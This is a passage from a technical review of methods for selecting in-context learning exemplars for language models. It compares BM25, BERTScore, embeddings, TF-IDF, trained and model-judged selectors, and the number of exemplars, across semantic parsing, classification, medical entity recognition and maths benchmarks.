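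BERTScore-Recall and cosine similarity used different encoders, which may have skewed the comparison, so Gupta and colleagues repeated it on semantic parsing with the same plain BERT encoder for both. BERTScore-Recall still did better with all five models they tried, by 4.8 points (GPT-Neo) to 8.7 points (StarCoder), and it stayed 2 to 3 points ahead of BM25. So in semantic parsing, at least, matching token by token seems to pick better exemplars than comparing one embedding per sentence.

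Choosing exemplars as a set often mattered more than the metric. On the calendar requests that combine two kinds of skill, Codex scored 11.9 with cosine similarity, 31.5 with BERTScore-Recall and 61.2 with Set-BSR. Set selection can also help BM25, but only when BM25 counts phrases. With single words, set selection lowered Codex's average from 60.9 to 56.4. With phrases of up to four words, it raised the average from 59.1 to 64.5. This is better than BERTScore-Recall without set selection, and it requires no neural network.

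Selection makes such a large difference in this task because the model has to write in a formal language whose function names and nesting it probably can't guess from the request alone. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) offer some evidence on this in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*. They took GPT-Neo's outputs, blanked out names and other words copied from the request, and checked whether the remaining structure matched that of an exemplar in the prompt.

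On MTOP, the dataset of requests to a voice assistant, 84.5% of outputs had the same structure as an exemplar. Of these, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of the other outputs. On BREAK, where the model divides a question into steps, 41.1% of outputs matched an exemplar's structure, and 58.0% of these were correct, compared with 14.5% of the rest. Part of the gap may be because common structures are also easier, but an exemplar with the right structure clearly helps a lot. Eight exemplars drawn at random from a pool of thousands will often not include one.

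### Classification and the MNLI result

Outside semantic parsing, BERTScore-Recall sometimes beats BM25 by a wide margin. The most striking gain is on MNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-Neo scored 41.9% with random exemplars, 44.0% with cosine similarity, 42.2% with BM25 and 76.7% with BERTScore-Recall. Random guessing would score about 33%, so GPT-Neo could barely do the task with exemplars from the first three methods.

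The 34.5-point gain from changing the metric may be due to the encoder that computed BERTScore, a version of DeBERTa with extra training on MNLI itself. To learn that task, the encoder had to represent whether one sentence implies another. Two pairs of sentences with similar embeddings would then tend to have the same label, and GPT-Neo could score well by repeating the labels it saw in the prompt.

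The results on other tasks fit this explanation. Six of the nine tasks outside semantic parsing are about the relation between two texts, as MNLI is.

| Task | GPT-Neo, BM25 | GPT-Neo, BERTScore-Recall | LLaMA-13B, BM25 | LLaMA-13B, BERTScore-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply the other?) | 42.2 | 76.7 | 62.8 | 82.0 |
| RTE (the same, other texts) | 50.9 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
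| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 58.1 | 81.1 | 63.3 | 85.6 |
| PAWS (paraphrases with swapped words) | 55.2 | 75.0 | 58.8 | 77.5 |
| MRPC (paraphrases from news) | 57.6 | 70.1 | 62.5 | 72.8 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 71.3 | 86.4 | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 82.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| DROP (numerical reading questions) | 12.6 | 13.9 | 31.7 | 34.3 |

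With LLaMA-13B, the gain averages 13.6 points on the six tasks about pairs of texts and 2.7 points on the other three.

The test that used the same encoder for both metrics covered only semantic parsing, so it can't explain the MNLI gain. A fair check would rerun MNLI with an encoder that wasn't trained on it, and would also report how often a simple vote of the exemplars' labels gives the right answer. Without that check, the gain is evidence about the encoder rather than about BERTScore-Recall. The gain may also have little practical use, since anyone with an encoder trained on MNLI could use it to label the sentences directly.

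On SST-2, random exemplars beat both cosine similarity and BM25 with all three models that Gupta and colleagues tested on the full set of tasks. GPT-Neo, for example, scored 86.9% with random exemplars, 81.9% with cosine similarity and 82.6% with BM25. The likely reason is that reviews with similar wording are often about similar films and not equally favourable. As Narnoli and Surdeanu found, the nearest neighbours' labels are often a poor guide on this dataset. Set-BSR scored 89.8% with GPT-Neo, just below BERTScore-Recall. (One summary table in the paper gives it 61.5%, but that is its MNLI score, apparently in the wrong column.)

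Choosing exemplars by similarity can help one model and hurt another from the same family. On MRPC, switching from random exemplars to those chosen by cosine similarity lowered LLaMA-13B's score from 72.3% to 57.1% but raised LLaMA-7B's from 33.8% to 46.6%. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, particularly in classification, where a shift towards one label can change accuracy a lot.

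Choosing exemplars as a set didn't help on these tasks overall. Set-BSR averaged 67.3% with LLaMA-13B, compared with 69.8% for BERTScore-Recall. A single exemplar can show everything a yes-or-no classification requires, so there is less to gain from covering several parts of the query.

The choice of metric mattered much less for Codex on reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, Codex scored 60.6% with random exemplars, 64.8% with BM25 and 68.1% with BERTScore-Recall. On DROP, it scored 62.7%, 66.9% and 68.1%, respectively. Codex could presumably already do most of what these questions required, and the answers are numbers or phrases, so it had no unfamiliar format to learn from the exemplars.

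### Seven benchmarks with no overall winner

Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara published a more recent comparison in November 2026. They tested eight open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, always with five exemplars. In the table, "Embeddings" means ranking by the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, and MMR penalises candidates that resemble exemplars already chosen. Each figure is the average gain over zero-shot, in percentage points.

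| Benchmark | Random | BM25 | Embeddings | MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | 2.7 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| AQUA (multiple-choice maths) | 3.1 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| SUBJ (is a sentence subjective?) | 7.5 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 16.5 |
| QNLI | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| SST-2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| SST-5 (sentiment on five levels) | −1.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions on background facts) | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

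No method was best on every benchmark. Embeddings did best on four, counting StrategyQA, where they had the smallest loss, and BM25 did best on two. Residual Explanation Search, the paper's own method, had the highest average on SST-2 (6.1). It beat MMR in 34 of the 56 combinations of model and benchmark but beat plain embeddings in only 16.

Accuracy with BM25 and with embeddings never differs by more than 2.6 points, and on five of the seven benchmarks the difference is within about 0.6. Results varied much more across the eight models. On MathQA, for example, the gain from BM25 had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The choice between BM25 and embeddings probably matters little on tasks like these, and it would be better to test both on the model in question.

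MMR, which penalises similarity between exemplars, gained only 4.6 points on MathQA, less than half as much as either plain ranking. This fits Li and colleagues' point that many of the questions follow templates. For example, one query asks for the rate of interest on 20 shares bought at a discount, and the pool contains the same question with 40 shares and different prices. In such a pool, several near-copies may be more useful than one near-copy and four unrelated problems.

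Some StrategyQA questions give little indication of the facts needed to answer them. One asks whether the ship that recovered the Apollo 13 crew was named after a World War II battle. Embeddings found exemplars about other Apollo missions and moon landings, but they didn't name the ship. The model answered incorrectly both with these exemplars and with random ones.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by embedding each question together with its answer and supporting facts. They embedded the chosen exemplars in the same way, then measured how closely a weighted sum of the exemplars' embeddings could reproduce the question's:

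Score = 1 − min ‖q − Σ αᵢ xᵢ‖² / ‖q‖²

Here q is the embedding of the question with its solution, xᵢ is the embedding of exemplar i with its solution, and the weights αᵢ are the values that give the closest fit. A score of 1 means the exemplars reproduce q exactly. Exemplars chosen by embeddings scored 0.91 on MathQA, 0.71 on AQUA and 0.35 on StrategyQA. Random exemplars scored 0.28, 0.26 and 0.05.

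The low score on StrategyQA is consistent with its exemplars lacking the necessary facts, but doesn't prove that they did. Two texts can have similar embeddings without containing the same facts, and StrategyQA's pool of 1,603 questions was also by far the smallest of the seven.

The format of the exemplars may also have lowered accuracy on StrategyQA. Random exemplars lowered it too, so a poor choice of exemplars can't be the only cause. Each exemplar gave the answer before the reasoning, and the program took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model therefore couldn't work through the facts before answering, which current models normally do. These results are weak evidence of how exemplars affect a model that reasons first.

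The study also found that the best source of embeddings depends on the selection rule. With plain ranking, embeddings from the answering model's middle layers matched or beat those from a separate sentence encoder on most benchmarks. Middle-layer embeddings generally lowered accuracy with MMR, where last-layer embeddings did better. A comparison between two selection rules may therefore give a different result with another encoder.

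### Finding medical terms

A simpler metric than BM25 did surprisingly well in *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (Ge, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The model had to find and label medical terms in a text. In "I was a codeine addict", for instance, it should label "codeine addict" as a clinical effect of drug use. It got credit only if both the exact words and the label were right.

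The study compared TF-IDF with three neural methods: sentence embeddings, ColBERT and DPR (the neural retriever from the Wikipedia experiment). The answering models were GPT-4, LLaMA 3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each dataset, the table gives the best selection method and its F1 score, averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | 5 exemplars | 10 exemplars | 20 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases in articles) | TF-IDF, 84.0 | TF-IDF, 85.0 | TF-IDF, 84.0 |
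| NCBI (diseases in abstracts) | TF-IDF, 54.9 | TF-IDF, 55.5 | TF-IDF, 56.7 |
| Med-Mentions (many kinds of medical concept) | TF-IDF, 36.3 | TF-IDF, 37.6 | TF-IDF, 38.6 |
| MIMIC III (hospital notes) | TF-IDF, 72.2 | ColBERT, 73.9 | Embeddings, 70.3 |
| Reddit-Impacts (posts about opioid use) | Embeddings, 29.9 | DPR, 31.3 | Embeddings, 36.5 |

TF-IDF came first in ten of the fifteen cases, including all nine that involve published research. Reddit-Impacts was the clear exception. Research papers use standard names for diseases and chemicals, so matching words easily finds exemplars with the same term. People posting about opioids describe the same experience in many ways, and Ge and colleagues suggest that embeddings handle this variety better.

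The average gains over random exemplars show how close the two leading methods were. (The figures are in F1 points.)

| Selection | 5 exemplars | 10 exemplars | 20 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 8.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Sentence embeddings | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| DPR | 6.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| ColBERT | 7.3 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, TF-IDF gave the best results with both 5 and 10 exemplars. With 10, however, the average gain was larger for sentence embeddings. The two methods never differ by more than 0.7 points, so it would be fairer to call them equal. The evidence that ColBERT is a poor choice is stronger, since it also did much worse than BM25 in the slot-filling experiment by Lepagnol and colleagues. Both tasks consist of labelling particular words, so an exemplar containing the same words with their correct labels is very informative.

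In a separate test with LLaMA 3-70B, Ge and colleagues limited the pool of candidate exemplars to 50, 100 or 200 labelled texts. A pool of 100 did about as well as the whole training set, and on MIMIC III a pool of 200 did better. A small pool is useful in medicine because labelling requires experts.

### Why a similar exemplar may not help

All of these metrics rank exemplars by resemblance to the query, but the aim is to make the model's answer correct. Rubin and colleagues give an example in which the two clearly differ. The query, from BREAK, is "Give the code of the airport with the least flights." The model has to divide it into steps:

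1. Find the airports.
2. Find the flights of each.
3. Count them.
4. Keep the airport with the lowest count.
5. Return its code.

A selector that favoured exemplars whose outputs shared words ranked "What destination has the fewest number of flights?" first. This exemplar is about almost the same subject as the test question, but its solution stops at step 4. Rubin and colleagues' own selector ranked "What is the code of the city with the most students?" first. That exemplar is about a different subject, but its solution has all five steps, with "highest" instead of "lowest". The model answered correctly with the exemplars from Rubin and colleagues' selector and incorrectly with those from the other.

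BM25 would score the question about flights highly because "flights" is probably a rarer word than "code" or "most". BERTScore should give similar results, since "destination" is close to "airport" and "fewest" to "least". Neither metric uses the exemplar's output, where the missing fifth step would show.

In classification, the important difference between similar texts is usually their label. Two film reviews can mention the same genre, actors and plot but reach opposite conclusions, so the nearest neighbours may mislead the model. On StrategyQA, the information the model lacks is in neither the query nor the exemplars. A better similarity metric could help only with the classification problem, and only if it represented opinion more strongly than subject.

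### Training a selector on correct answers

A trained selector aims at usefulness more directly. Rubin and colleagues trained theirs, EPR (efficient prompt retriever), as follows:

1. Take a training pair (x, y) and use BM25 to find 50 other training pairs whose outputs resemble y.
2. Put each of the 50 into a prompt on its own, followed by x, and record the probability that GPT-Neo gives to the correct output y.
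3. Mark the five candidates with the highest probability as good and the five with the lowest as bad.
4. Repeat for the rest of the training set, then train two BERT encoders, one for queries and one for exemplars, to tell the good candidates from the bad.

The similarity sim(x, e) between a query x and an exemplar e is the inner product of their embeddings, which is the top half of the cosine formula. For a good exemplar e⁺ and a set of bad ones e⁻, training minimises

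−log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻))) ]

The loss is 0.31 if the good exemplar has a similarity of 2 and a single bad one has a similarity of 1, but it rises to 0.69 if both have a similarity of 2. Training therefore pushes the good exemplar closer to the query than the bad ones.

The exemplar encoder uses each exemplar's output as well as its input, while BM25 and BERTScore-Recall normally use only the input. After training, selection takes little compute because the encoder can process the whole pool in advance.

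Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three semantic parsing datasets with as many exemplars as would fit into GPT-Neo's 2,048 tokens.

| Selection | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Ranking that uses the correct output | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

EPR beat BM25 by 6 to 11 points. The last row comes from applying the probability test from step 2 to the query itself, which requires the correct output and so isn't possible in practice. It shows how much accuracy a better selector could add with the same pool and model, which on SMCalFlow is almost 20 points over EPR.

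EPR also worked for larger models, even though GPT-Neo had scored the exemplars used to train it. GPT-3's accuracy on MTOP was 52.5% with BM25 and 62.6% with EPR. When Rubin and colleagues tested Codex on BREAK, the result was 29.3% with Codex scoring the exemplars and 29.5% with GPT-Neo scoring them, so the smaller model was good enough there.

Gupta and colleagues got less favorable results for EPR. In their semantic parsing tests, it beat BERTScore-Recall with GPT-Neo (38.3% against 34.1%) but lost with Codex (58.5% against 61.2%), where it also fell behind BM25. With Codex, EPR scored slightly higher than BERTScore-Recall on the ordinary splits. On the compositional splits, however, it scored only 44.3%, compared with 52.8% for BM25. Training the selector apparently helps less with combinations that were not in its training data.

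On GSM8K, Codex scored 61.7% with EPR, one point higher than with random exemplars and three lower than with BM25. GPT-Neo can solve hardly any of these problems, so the probabilities it gives to correct solutions are presumably a poor guide to which exemplars help.

CEIL, a later method, starts from EPR and trains a model to choose exemplars as a set, favouring exemplars similar to the query but different from one another. It raised Codex's semantic parsing average to 64.0%, still below the 70.3% that Set-BSR reached without any task-specific training. CEIL beat Set-BSR by 38.1% to 35.8% with GPT-Neo, the model that supplied its training signal. These results suggest that a trained selector is most worthwhile when the queries resemble the training data and the model that scores the exemplars can do the task.

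In *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed what such selectors learn on ten datasets and identified two factors. The selectors combine several levels of general similarity between the query's and the exemplar's inputs. They also take into account how similar the exemplar's output is to the output the query needs. The second factor fits the airport example, where the outputs shared all five steps.

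This offers a fairly simple explanation of what BM25 and BERTScore miss. The correct output is unknown during selection, but a trained selector can learn which features of a query predict it. For instance, "Give the code of" in a question predicts a final step that returns a code. The same analysis also led to two simpler selection methods, one for each factor, that skip the compute-intensive step of collecting a language model's judgments.

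### Asking a model which exemplars would help

Another option is to ask a model whether an exemplar would be useful. Song, Li and Xu did this in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (November 2026) with Jev, a type of model that gives a probability for each of several possible decisions. They first used sentence embeddings to find the 20 exemplars nearest to the query. Jev then took the query with each exemplar and its label, and estimated the probability that the exemplar would help classify the query. They put the exemplars with the highest probabilities in the prompt.

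The table shows average accuracy with eight exemplars on five classification datasets: TREC, SST-2, SST-5, AG News and MNLI. Song and colleagues used two open versions of Jev, with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

| Answering model | Nearest neighbours | Re-ranked by 4B Jev | Re-ranked by 9B Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 64.1 | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.8 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 78.0 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
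| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

The gains were 3.3 to 6.3 points for the two small models and 1.2 to 3.5 points for the two larger ones. TREC, which involves classifying questions by the type of answer they call for, contributed the most for three of the four models. Re-ranking with the 4B Jev raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on TREC from 84.8% to 95.2%. A question asking who invented the telephone and one asking when it was invented are close neighbours but call for different types of answer. A judge given the task description and the label can detect this difference.

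Song and colleagues also compared the new exemplars with those they replaced by putting each one alone in a prompt and checking whether the model answered correctly. The new exemplars were better on most datasets for Qwen3-1.7B, but worse on SST-2 and MNLI for Llama3.2-1B.

Adding exemplars lowered Llama3.2-1B's accuracy on SST-2. The model scored 89.7% with no exemplars, 65.5% with the eight nearest and about 61% after re-ranking, so choosing better exemplars is little use for this model on this task.

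It is also not entirely clear where the gains come from. Both versions of Jev are larger than the two small answering models and are given the exemplars' labels. A judge that can classify the query itself may simply favor exemplars with the label it predicts, which the smaller model can then copy. This would raise accuracy without the exemplars teaching the smaller model anything about the task. It would also partly explain why larger models gain less, since they have less to learn from the judge. Song and colleagues don't separate this effect from the rest of the gains.

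Re-ranking 20 candidates requires 20 runs of Jev per query, so the researchers also trained a small network to imitate its judgments. With four exemplars, the version that imitated the 4B Jev raised the average for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 84.0% to 85.8%, and for Qwen3.8-Flash from 85.6% to 86.6%. These averages use only 500 test items per dataset. The paper also reports two nearest-neighbour averages for Llama3.1-8B with four exemplars, 74.8% in one table and 78.5% in another, which is a reason not to rely much on differences of a point or two.

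When people disagree about what a good response to a query would be, an exemplar's usefulness depends partly on whose preferences it reflects. *SPICA* (2024) took the preferences of different groups into account when choosing exemplars, and people rated the resulting answers up to 0.16 points higher on a 5-point scale than answers based on similarity alone. Even the largest gain was small, but it came from information about the raters that comparing the text of a query and an exemplar would not provide.

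## How many exemplars to include

Most of the experiments in the previous section kept k fixed, usually at five or eight. A larger k shows the model more of the task, including labels and awkward cases that a small set would miss. But selection starts with the highest-scoring exemplars, so each one added after that is usually a weaker match. In the aspirin pool, BM25 has already added the ladder and fish questions by k = 3. A longer prompt also takes more compute and gives the model more text that could distract it. Studies disagree about the best k, partly because they used different tasks, pools and models.

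### Weaker matches as k grows

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented Chinese text-to-SQL generation for conversational bibliographic search*, measured how quickly the matches get worse. The task was to turn Chinese questions about library books into SQL database queries. For each test question, they compared the SQL in the chosen exemplars with the correct SQL, ignoring details specific to the database. A score of 1 means the two share all their remaining elements.

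| Selection | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.7994 | 0.7925 | 0.7879 |
| Question embeddings | 0.8911 | 0.8818 | 0.8687 |
| Question embeddings with extra training | 0.9828 | 0.9825 | 0.9807 |

If these figures are averages over the exemplars in a prompt, the second exemplar chosen by ordinary embeddings scored about 0.873 and the next three about 0.860. Some of this drop is probably noise, because the scores for random exemplars drop too, and the number of exemplars can't affect how good a random one is on average.

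The embeddings with extra training hardly get worse, probably because of the pool's makeup. It held 595 questions, exactly five for each of 119 question types. A selector that recognises the type can find five good matches, but a sixth exemplar would have to come from another type.

Accuracy kept rising with more exemplars, even though the added ones were weaker matches. DeepSeek-V3's queries returned the right result 67.2% of the time with no exemplars, 90.6% with one random exemplar, and 94.3%, 95.1% and 96.6% with one, two and five similar exemplars. Most of the gain came from including any exemplar at all, presumably because it showed the database's conventions. Going from one similar exemplar to five added only 2.3 percentage points.

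### A peak for some models

Adding more exemplars can lower accuracy. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel et al., 2025) tested up to 160 exemplars on classifying software requirements as functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (qualities such as speed or security). It used two datasets, PROMISE and the larger PURE, and compared choosing exemplars at random, by sentence embeddings and by TF-IDF.

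TF-IDF gave the best result on PROMISE for six of the seven models. The seventh and smallest, LLaMA-3.2-3B, did best with random exemplars. With more than 20 exemplars, it either labelled every requirement functional or seemed to assign labels at random. The table shows the results on PURE as the number of TF-IDF exemplars grew.

| Model | Effect of more exemplars on PURE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B | Best at about 5 to 20, then a gradual decline |
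| DeepSeek-V3 | Rises, then levels off |
| Mistral-7B | Keeps improving |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Declines from the start |

Tang and colleagues call this decline "over-prompting". The decline was steeper for small models on a harder version of the task, sorting PROMISE into twelve classes. The performance of the two LLaMA models and Gemma-3-4B fell sharply on this version, while the GPT models lost little and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 exemplars.

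The best k also depended on the labels. PROMISE's labels follow an old edition of an industry standard. When Tang and colleagues relabelled the dataset to match the 2023 edition, every model performed best with fewer exemplars than before. They suggest this is because the new labels are closer to what the models learned in training. This is plausible, but the relabelling also cut the classes from twelve to nine and dropped some ambiguous ones, so the task may have become easier.

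There may be no number of exemplars at which performance typically peaks. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models with 0 to 15 random exemplars on MNLI, QNLI and SciTail, a similar dataset that uses school science questions. The table gives the number of exemplars (k) with the best F1 score, averaged over ten random sets.

| Model | MNLI | QNLI | SciTail |
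|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values are less precise than they look, because in some cases very few exemplars worked almost as well as the best number. But Phi-4-mini did badly on MNLI with anything up to five exemplars, and with only one it gave nearly every query the same label. With 15, its F1 was 0.806, about the same as Gemma 2's 0.809. Someone who tested only k = 1 and k = 5 would have wrongly concluded that exemplars don't work for this model.

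A single exemplar can also bias predictions towards or away from a label. When Llama 3.2 saw one MNLI exemplar labelled "neutral", about 61% of its predictions would have had to change to match the true distribution of labels. The figure was 28% with one "entailment" exemplar and 26% with none. Including at least one exemplar of each label therefore seems sensible for classification, if there are few enough labels.

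### Prompts with hundreds of exemplars

Gemini 1.5 Pro can read two million tokens at once, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. With that much room, selecting exemplars might no longer be necessary. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, with 64 exemplars per prompt.

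Exemplars chosen by embedding similarity did significantly better than random ones in only 5 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the five were in classification, and none involved Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a 95% threshold, one or two such results would be expected by chance. Similarity helped when there were few exemplars, but the advantage shrank as more were added. Baek and colleagues suggest this is because 64 exemplars, however they were chosen, usually enclosed over 80% of the region of embedding space that the whole dataset enclosed.

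Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), who also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, concluded nearly the opposite in *Refract ICL*, that selection remains important even with thousands of exemplars. The table converts their reported gains over zero-shot into scores from 0 to 1. The COUNTFACT task is to recognise statements that describe what did not happen, and the translation task uses technical documentation.

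| Task | Selection | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS slot filling | Random | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| COUNTFACT | Random | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| English to Japanese | Random | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | TF-IDF | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

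On COUNTFACT, TF-IDF's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02, which matches what Baek and colleagues describe. On ATIS, it shrinks to 0.04. In translation, it doesn't shrink, and five exemplars chosen by TF-IDF beat 100 random ones.

The translation results may differ because the exemplar pools differ. Technical documentation repeats a lot of phrasing, so its pool probably contains sentences very close to the query, as Agrawal and colleagues found with medical and legal texts. Baek and colleagues translated general sentences, which are less likely to have close matches.

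Selection also helps less when the pool is small, because a selector that has to take a third of the pool can't do much better than random choice. Two random sets of 64 exemplars overlap by 32% on average if the pool has 200, but by 0.3% if it has 20,000. Baek and colleagues had Gemini write extra exemplars because some of their pools were too small to fill much of its context. Akula and colleagues used up to 2,000 exemplars on ATIS, so their pool was clearly much larger, and selection still beat random choice there.

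The two studies also differ in their standards of evidence. Baek and colleagues required statistical significance, with only three runs per setting for translation and summarisation, so they could easily have missed small gains. Akula and colleagues report scores without a significance test. The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and it is reasonable to expect selection to matter at large k mainly when the pool is large and contains near-matches.

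*AdapShot* (2026), a paper on a method that adjusts k for each query, cites a similar distinction by Zou and colleagues. Models could handle prompts of 64,000 tokens on tasks that require only the exemplars resembling the query, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that require learning from all the exemplars.

Akula and colleagues also warn that raising k without careful selection can hurt performance, but their clearest drops occurred even with careful selection. On ATIS with TF-IDF, Flan-PaLM 2, which can read about 8,000 tokens, fell from 0.83 at k = 10 to 0.16 at k = 30. An early Gemini model with room for 32,000 tokens fell from 0.92 at k = 30 to 0.83 at k = 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed level, so the cause is more likely the other two models' limited ability to use long prompts than the choice of exemplars. Baek and colleagues saw accuracy fall even in long-context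 models once exemplars took up more than about a quarter of the available context, although they sometimes had to repeat exemplars to fill that much of it.

TF-IDF often did better than trained retrievers in Akula and colleagues' tests, but not always. With ten exemplars and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it led a retriever trained on many tasks by 0.11 on COUNTFACT and 0.05 on ATIS, and trailed it by 0.04 in translation. (Another trained retriever has exactly the same translation scores as TF-IDF at every k for both Gemini models, which looks like a copying error in the paper.)

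### A few similar exemplars and many fixed ones

Random exemplars have a practical advantage in long prompts because the same set can serve every query. If every prompt starts with the same exemplars, the model can process them once and reuse the cached result. Dynamic selection prevents this because it chooses different exemplars for each query.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combine the two approaches. Their prompts contain 30 to 180 fixed exemplars, which stay in the cache, followed by the 20 exemplars most similar to the query.

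Suppose that k = 200 and that the query and each exemplar are 100 tokens long. If the selector picks 200 new exemplars for each query, the model processes 20,100 tokens per query. With 180 exemplars in the cache, it processes only the 20 similar ones and the query, or 2,100 tokens. For 1,000 queries, the total falls from 20.1 million tokens to about 2.1 million, including the 18,000 needed to fill the cache once.

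The model also has to compare tokens with one another, a step called attention. Golchin and colleagues take its cost as proportional to n² for a prompt of n tokens without a cache. With c tokens in the cache, s in the similar exemplars and t in the query, the cost is

c(s + t) + (s + t)² = n(s + t)

The computation therefore falls by a factor of n / (s + t). In the example, this is 20,100 / 2,100, or 9.6. With k = 50, the factor is only 5,100 / 2,100, or 2.4, because the 20 similar exemplars make up a much larger share of the prompt. These figures roughly agree with the reductions Golchin and colleagues report, about tenfold at k = 200 and twofold at k = 50.

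They describe the hybrid as needing about as much computation as a fully fixed set, which seems generous. In the example, a fixed set leaves only the query's 100 tokens to process, while the hybrid leaves 2,100. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the similar exemplars improve the answers.

Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks, with pools of up to 100,000 exemplars. On TREC, which has 50 question types, using only similar exemplars gave almost no further gain after k = 50, while random ones were still improving results at 200. On MetaTool, where the model chooses a software tool for a request, similar exemplars did no better than zero-shot, but random ones helped. A hybrid that combined similar exemplars with a fixed random set matched the best single method on each task and sometimes beat it. Choosing the fixed set by clustering the test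 queries worked about equally well, but it requires a batch of queries in advance.

Another test used a pool of only 100 exemplars on three reasoning tasks. Replacing part of the pool with second copies of the exemplars most similar to the query worked better than putting the whole pool into the prompt. The gain was about 3 to 6%, but each test set had 150 questions, so this may be only five to nine answers. Akula and colleagues also repeat exemplars, choosing those the model gets wrong zero-shot and attaching its wrong answer to each. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, repetition raised the score on one classification task from 0.71 to 0.74 and made no difference on six of the other ten tasks.

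### Strong models with no exemplars

For many tasks, the best k for a strong model may be zero. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* on two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each exemplar included a worked solution, and every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step. They chose eight exemplars using seven methods, including nearest neighbours and MMR.

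With recent models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones, accuracy with exemplars was mostly about the same as zero-shot or lower. Changing the number of exemplars, k, didn't help much, and the best settings beat zero-shot by only about 0.2 points. Exemplars helped older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, which agrees with older results in which exemplars raised accuracy a lot.

Exemplars helped strong models mainly by showing them how to format the answer. A common scoring program for GSM8K takes the last number in the output as the answer, but zero-shot models often put the answer in a box and then wrote more. With exemplars, they learned to end with the number. Even exemplars with their questions and solutions replaced by "xxx" helped, as long as they kept the phrase "So the answer is". Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring program, zero-shot prompting scored higher.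 Researchers who report a gain from exemplars on such a task should therefore check how they extract the answers.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the exemplars, but one of their results doesn't fit this very well. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight exemplars, but only 91 of these were on the same questions. Adding the exemplars therefore left accuracy almost unchanged while correcting 92 answers and spoiling 91 others. This doesn't prove that the model learned from the exemplars, because small changes to a prompt can shift answers in this way whatever their content.

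Some models do clearly worse with worked exemplars. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), the maths model Mathstral scored 83.8% on GSM8K zero-shot and at most 74.1% with human-written solutions as exemplars. A Qwen model scored 88.6% zero-shot and at most 83.4% with such exemplars. The gap remained however the researchers extracted the answers.

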